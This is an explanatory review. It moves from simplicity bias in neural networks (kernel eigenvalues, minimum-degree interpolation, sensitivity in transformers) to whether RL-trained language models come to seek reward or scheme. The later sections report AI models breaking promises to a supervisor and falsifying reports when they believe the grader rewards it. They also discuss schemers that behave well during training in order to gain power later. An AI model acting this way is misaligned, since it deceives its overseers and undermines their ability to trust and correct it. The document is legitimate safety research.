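Unlike the perceptron, a wide network with a hidden layer can compute $x_1x_2$. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, prove that on uniformly distributed ±1 inputs, every product of inputs is an eigenfunction of a wide fully connected network's kernel. This holds for both the neural tangent kernel and the Gaussian-process kernel of random networks. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ depends only on the degree $k$. If $x_1$ is always +1 in training and the label is $x_2$, a network with a fixed kernel and zero initial output learns

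$$f=\frac{\lambda_1\,x_2+\lambda_2\,x_1x_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2},$$

the same formula as for colour and shape. With $d$ inputs, $\lambda_k$ typically shrinks as $d^{-k}$. If the constants in front are equal, the product's share is about 9% with 10 inputs and 1% with 100.

Yang and Salman prove only that the eigenvalues never rise from one even degree to the next or from one odd degree to the next, and the eigenvalues need not fall with every step in degree. They also repeated the sampling experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues with 10,000 random networks. One function accounted for more than 10% of the ReLU networks. With an S-shaped activation function and large weights, no function appeared twice. In a 32-layer version of that network, the kernel had equal eigenvalues at every odd degree and zero at every even one, so the network did not favor low degree among the functions it produced.

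The neural tangent kernel generally gives high degrees a larger share than the Gaussian-process kernel does, so training all the layers should mix in more of the high-degree rule than training only the last layer.

### Training with part of the inputs missing

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied how networks behave on a region of inputs left out of training. They propose that networks learn the *minimum-degree interpolator*. Of all the functions that fit the training data, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, with ties broken at the next degree down, and so on. If $x_1$ is always +1 in training and the target is $x_1x_2+x_1x_3x_4$, the minimum-degree interpolator is $x_2+x_3x_4$. The function $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ also fits the data and has degree 2, but its squared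 degree-2 coefficients sum to 2 rather than 1.

This function is always unique. When two inputs are always equal, it splits the weight evenly between them, because two coefficients of ½ have a smaller sum of squares than a single coefficient of 1.

Abbe and colleagues prove the result for three models:

- *Random features*, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights change. The target depends on a fixed number of inputs while the total number $d$ grows. Representing a product of degree $k$ takes output weights whose squares add up to about $d^k$, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit.
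- Diagonal linear networks with at least two layers, a single bias at the output and small starting weights.
- Fully connected linear networks with two layers and small starting weights, provided that the second layer starts out larger than the first. For deeper ones they offer a conjecture and supporting experiments.

The result means that the linear networks ignore an input that never changes and use their output bias instead. A perceptron doesn't do this. If $x_1$ and the label are both always +1, gradient descent from zero raises $b$ and $w_1$ equally, to ½ each. The output at $x_1=-1$ is then zero, so the perceptron favors neither the constant rule nor the rule that copies $x_1$. In the diagonal network, the bias starts moving at once, while the weights on $x_1$ have to grow from almost nothing, so the network learns the constant rule.

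The experiments used a 12-layer transformer with 15 input variables, trained on every combination of values outside the missing region. In one task, the target was $x_0x_1$ and training left out the cases where both variables were −1. The transformer learned a function very close to $x_0+x_1-1$, which gives −3 on the missing cases, where the target is +1. In another task, the product of three variables was always +1 in training, so each variable equalled the product of the other two. The target was made of these pairwise products, and the transformer replaced each product with the single variable equal to it.

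In a third task, the minimum-degree function that fits the training data takes longer to describe than the target. The inputs were arranged in a circle, and the target was the sum of the products of every three neighbouring inputs. The training data excluded every example in which the first three inputs were all −1, so the minimum-degree function needs a special exception for those three inputs. The transformer learned the function with the exception. Its error fell from 8.14 to 0.95 after Abbe and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the output when the inputs were reordered.

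They also show why training on short problems can fail to transfer to longer ones. For example, if a network is trained on the parity $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ using only inputs with at most one −1, the minimum-degree function that fits the training data is $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4-3$. This function gives −7 instead of +1 when all four variables are −1. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the analysis to inputs other than ±1.

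### Where the minimum-degree rule fails

A four-layer ReLU network and a very wide two-layer network learned mixtures that kept part of the high-degree product. In the four-layer network, a higher learning rate increased that part, though it stayed below half.

Random features models with ReLU units have trouble learning products of odd degree from 3 up, because their eigenvalues for those degrees are unusually small. Abbe and colleagues fixed $x_0$ at +1 during training, which made $x_3x_4x_5$ and $x_0x_3x_4x_5$ interchangeable. The model gave the two products equal coefficients, so they cancel when $x_0=-1$. With a polynomial activation function, it learned the lower-degree product, $x_3x_4x_5$.

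Irrelevant inputs also affect which rule a network learns. A transformer trained on the parity of four inputs, with one held fixed during training, almost recovered the full parity when it received only those four inputs. Adding a few irrelevant inputs made it ignore the fixed input.

The most striking exception is the smallest case itself, placed among 16 inputs. Abbe and colleagues changed the transformer so that each position could draw only on earlier ones, and removed the signals that tell it where each input stands. With the first input fixed and the second as the label, the average learned function was

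$$0.45\,x_1+0.55\,x_0x_1,$$

where $x_0$ is the fixed input. On conflict inputs, the product narrowly outweighs the single input. When they fixed the second input instead, the product's coefficient was −0.02. Restoring the position signals reduced the 0.55 to 0.17. No account that looks only at the two rules could predict this, because the rules are the same in all three versions.

### Transformers and sensitivity

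Work on transformers more often measures simplicity by sensitivity, the number of single flips that change the answer. For a function with outputs of ±1, the average sensitivity is the average degree of its products, weighted by their squared coefficients. It is 2 for $x_1x_2$ but 1 for $x_2$ and both mixed rules, so sensitivity can't explain why gradient descent prefers $x_2$ to the mixed rules.

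In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. With random weights, transformers computed less sensitive functions than LSTMs, especially when the weights were large. During training on 1,000 40-bit strings with random labels, sensitivity rose in both, but the transformers computed less sensitive functions when training error reached zero.

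The difference affected what the networks could learn. With 30,000 examples of a parity over 4 of 40 bits, transformers generalised well, while LSTMs fitted the training data but stayed near 50% accuracy on new inputs. The reverse happened on the parity of all 40 bits. Transformers also learned the 4-bit parity when 5–20% of the training labels were wrong. Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that the low-sensitivity bias doesn't directly explain this success. They also did not find lower sensitivity in transformers on two collections of reviews.

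One explanation is that sensitive functions fill little of the weight space. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) argues that transformers computing them sit at isolated points with very sharp minima. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove a related result about volume. For long enough inputs of length $N$, a random transformer of width $D$ with $L$ layers almost surely has at least

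$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

inputs on which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no such inputs, so the transformers that compute it for all lengths have zero volume.

The rule "copy the first bit" has none either, so the theorem also excludes it. Yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn this rule reliably at moderate lengths. For a transformer with a width of 64 and two layers, the formula gives more inputs than exist when $N$ is below 65, so the theorem cannot apply to inputs that short. Zero volume in the limit is therefore poor evidence about which rule a transformer learns in practice.

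Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Trapped by simplicity*. They flipped some input bits at random after computing each label. The rule that best predicts labels from noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true rule. Across 3,200 random rules, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs, but their accuracy on clean inputs fell as the gap in sensitivity between the two rules grew. In those cases the less sensitive rule also had a lower error on noisy inputs, which could by itself explain why the transformers learned it.

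Peters and colleagues therefore built a target for which the two rules had almost the same error but very different sensitivity. Transformers learned the less sensitive rule. When an extra term in the loss rewarded sensitivity, they learned the true rule, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. LSTMs learned neither, because they memorised the training data. The experiment is close to a test with two features that each predict the label perfectly, and changing only the reward for sensitivity changed which rule the transformers learned.

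### Parities and the amount of training

Paren compared transformers with ordinary fully connected networks on learning parities over a hidden half of the input bits. Given 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both succeeded on 16-bit inputs. With ten times as many examples, the fully connected network succeeded on 22-bit inputs, while the transformer got worse. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on training and test data for 18-bit inputs. In the last column, the number of steps grows with the data, so each example is used about 320 times in training.

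| Training examples | 10,000 steps (training / test) | Steps in proportion to data (training / test) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer could not fit even its training data. A Bayesian sampler would become more certain of the parity with more examples, so the optimiser caused this failure. Wrong labels harmed the transformers less than the fully connected networks, but longer parities harmed them more. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so architecture alone may not explain these differences.

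Paren's two-feature experiments always included a feature that was sometimes wrong. *Complexity Matters* (2024) likewise pairs a parity that always gives the label with a simpler one that is only correlated with it. But in the 16-bit experiment, a lower-degree rule almost certainly fits all 8,000 training labels too, since there are 14,893 products of six or fewer inputs that can be combined in a weighted sum. Both networks nevertheless learned the true parity, which has degree 8.

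The minimum-degree theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the training data include every input outside the missing region. A fixed kernel would not find the parity, since it gives all 12,870 products of eight inputs the same eigenvalue and 8,000 examples are too few to identify the right one. A network that learns its own features can concentrate on the relevant bits. The parity is also far shorter to describe than a sum of thousands of products, so description length, not degree, predicts which function is learned here, the reverse of the result with neighbouring inputs in a circle. With less data the outcome can change again, as when Xu and colleagues' network learned spurious low frequencies from a small sample of a parity.

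## Applying the accounts to the goals of language models

A language model can also score perfectly in training for more than one reason. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes responses, a *grader* scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader is often automatic, such as a program that runs tests on the model's code. Suppose it gives high scores only to responses that users would want. A model that tries to do what users want then scores the same as one that tries to do whatever the grader rewards. Their behaviour differs only when the grader's scores don't match what users want.

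In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the tendency to follow the grader *reward-seeking*. They compare it to a known case in which a video game agent earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

Developers can make a network use shape rather than colour by adding blue circles to the training data and labelling them by shape. Goals are different because in RL the grader's score takes the place of the label. When users and the grader disagree, the score always favours reward-seeking, provided the model can tell what the grader rewards. If developers notice the disagreement and correct the grader, the two goals earn the same score again. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that more varied training data would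 be enough to remove reward-seeking.

### Counting goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers the more dangerous possibility that a model behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Such a *schemer* could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well would help protect that goal from further training. A model that behaves well for other reasons needs a much more specific goal. Many more of the possible models that score well are therefore schemers than non-schemers, which seems to make a schemer more likely. Carlsmith thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of this *counting argument*.

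Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the number of possible goals is of little use without the probability that training produces each one. Suppose a million schemer goals and ten harmless goals would all produce good scores. If all are equally likely, the odds are 100,000 to 1 in favor of a schemer. If training is a billion times as likely to produce each harmless goal as each schemer goal, the odds are 10,000 to 1 against a schemer.

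Their main analogy is with overfitting. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, so a counting argument would predict that neural networks can't generalise. Experiments on feature choice also support the objection. The pure colour rule was one of about 10<sup>37</sup> that fitted Scimeca and colleagues' images, yet all 100 of their networks relied most on colour.

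Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument, which doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all. Belrose and Pope's best reply is that one could have made the same argument about overfitting. But engineers spent years learning to make networks generalise, and nobody has comparable experience preventing scheming.

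The overfitting analogy partly supports both sides. ReLU networks favour simple functions over a wide range of weight sizes, so they can generalise without delicate tuning. However, tanh networks with large random weights generalised badly in Mingard and colleagues' experiments. Engineers could reject such designs by measuring test accuracy, but they have no equally simple check for scheming, since a schemer would try to pass their tests.

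The total probability of scheming depends on both the number of schemer goals and the prior probability of each one. Many goals could offset a low probability for each, just as the number of complex functions nearly offset the bias against each one in Mingard and colleagues' ordered networks. Belrose and Pope's objection therefore means that the number of goals alone is not evidence for scheming, but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely.

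### Whether schemers have simpler goals

A related argument appeals to the simplicity of goals rather than their number. If almost any long-term goal would lead a model to score well, training could settle on a very simple one, while the goal developers intend may be complicated. Carlsmith finds this less persuasive than the counting argument, partly because the gain in simplicity seems small.

By a rough calculation, a model that already represents a million concepts needs at most about 20 bits to pick out any one of them. Replacing a goal built on one of these concepts with a simpler goal therefore saves at most about 20 bits, a tiny amount in a model with billions of weights. A schemer also needs extra reasoning to work out that it should behave well for now, which could outweigh this saving.

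But a saving that is small compared with the size of the model can still change the odds a lot. As with colour and shape, the size of the effect depends on the slope that relates bits to probability, which nobody has measured for goals. At a slope of 1, a saving of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million, but at a slope of 0.2 the factor is only 16.

Simplicity doesn't single out reward-seeking either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of simple goals that lead to the highest possible score. For example, a model might aim at whatever makes training reinforce its behaviour, rather than at the score itself. These goals could lead to different behaviour after training, and ruling out one would leave the others.

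### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To test which goal a model follows, Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs about what the grader and other parties prefer. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented these preferences as facts. Stating the preferences in a prompt would not have worked well, because the model might have disbelieved the statement or recognised a test. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply copy behaviour from them.

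Changing beliefs about the grader alone also gave unclear results. A model that learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style sometimes inferred that users preferred it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a feature, such as double quotation marks, and users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If $R$ is the share of responses with the feature, the measure is

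$$R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for}).$$

This score is 1 for a model that always follows the grader and −1 for one that always follows users, the same scale as the score for reliance on colour over shape. For the coding features, Højmark and colleagues converted each share to log-odds before subtracting, so that changes in shares close to 0% or 100% would still be visible.

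To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified which party a version had been trained to please. On three other kinds of coding task, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The original model had favoured the grader more strongly, and Højmark and colleagues attribute the remaining preference to incomplete training.

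They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single RL run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three neutral features of coding style, six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, and two directions of preference. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

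Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader preferred completion and leadership preferred honesty | Broke the promise when the preferences were reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
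| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. A task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding feature, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

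The effect does not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checked answers. Reward-seeking did not increase. The result for o3 may therefore depend on how much RL a model receives, which tasks it trains on or what it learned beforehand.

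### Why reward-seeking could spread

Højmark and colleagues measured which goal the model followed, but their experiments don't establish why it changed. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a mathematical way to think about such changes, based on the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simple version, each training step changes a response's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If a share $p$ of responses has some trait, that share changes by

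$$\Delta p = \eta\,p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the two $r$ terms are the average rewards of responses with and without the trait. A trait can spread even if the grader never checks for it. For instance, if confident responses happen to be correct more often, rewarding correctness also makes the model more confident. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*. They found that estimates from their equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during RL.

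If two strategies always earn the same reward, this simple version leaves the odds between them unchanged. That matches the Bayesian sampler's prediction for two features that both predict the labels perfectly, except that the prior odds now come from the pretrained model instead of random weights. Reward-seeking can become more likely relative to serving users only if it earns more reward or if something outside the simple version favours it.

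One such factor is how widely a strategy applies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

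Suppose, as a simplification, that one unit of training in an environment doubles the odds of every strategy that succeeds there, relative to strategies that fail. Twelve units in a single environment multiply the odds of both reward-seeking and a trick specific to that environment by 4,096. If the 12 units are instead spread across 12 environments, each with its own trick, the odds of reward-seeking still rise by a factor of 4,096, but the odds of each trick only double. Reward-seeking then ends up about twice as common as each trick, even if it starts out 1,000 times rarer.

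In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could similarly dominate after training even from a low starting probability, if the training was varied enough. The minimum variety needed, plotted against starting probability on logarithmic scales, was roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in starting probability multiplied the variety needed by about the same factor.

In the 12-environment example, however, doing what users want also gains a factor of 4,096 if the graders are accurate. The variety of environments explains why a general strategy would replace local tricks, but not why that strategy would be reward-seeking. Grader mistakes could favor reward-seeking. If doing what users want fails in one of the 12 environments, reward-seeking gains twice as much from one unit of training in each environment, and about 1,000 times as much from ten units in each.

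The description-length account has a similar implication. If serving users sometimes earns a low score, following the grader is the more accurate rule, and the model should switch to it after enough training. This would fit the trend in o3, but Højmark and colleagues did not measure how often o3's graders departed from what users wanted.

This explanation also suggests a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that an otherwise unwanted behaviour is acceptable there. Exploiting a flawed grader then no longer conflicts with the instructions. Redwood Research notes that this can bring the reward for well-aligned goals closer to the maximum. Højmark and colleagues caution that it only partly helps and can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

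### Pretraining, exploration and the missing measure

Most of the theories of feature choice start from random weights, but RL on a language model starts from weights that already encode much about users, graders and developers. Pretraining can change which feature is easier to extract, as it did for Lim and colleagues' classifier of cats and dogs. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please users suggests that earlier preferences can also survive further training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this dependence on training history directly, using more than 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar test environments. It found that salient features of the environment play an important part in how agents generalise, much as availability does for image classifiers.

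RL also changes its own training data. An image classifier trains on the same red circles whatever it has learned, but a language model in RL learns from responses it wrote. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that the reward can evaluate only the motivations that the model happens to explore. In the equation for $\Delta p$, a trait that never appears cannot spread, and a trait in half of all responses initially spreads about 25 times as fast as one in 1% of them, given the same advantage in reward. A toy model from the research group Geodesic, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, also shows a rich-get-richer effect. Small differences in the pretrained model could therefore affect which goal the model learns, and a posterior computed from a fixed dataset would not capture this effect.

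Researchers have no agreed way to measure a goal's complexity or the volume of weight space that implements it. The goals of serving users and following the grader can produce identical responses throughout training, so any difference in their complexity depends on which cases of conflict between them are counted. A goal is also harder to define than a colour rule, because the same goal can lead to different actions in models with different beliefs or abilities.

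One workable substitute would be the code length that Lovering and colleagues used to predict feature choice in language models. Starting from the same pretrained model, researchers could measure how much data it needs to learn each goal separately, then check whether it ends up with the easier goal after RL that rewards both equally. Højmark and colleagues' three versions of gpt-oss-120b hint at such a difference, since the model learned to please users less well than it learned the other goals. However, they trained those versions to validate their method and did not compare how much data each goal required.
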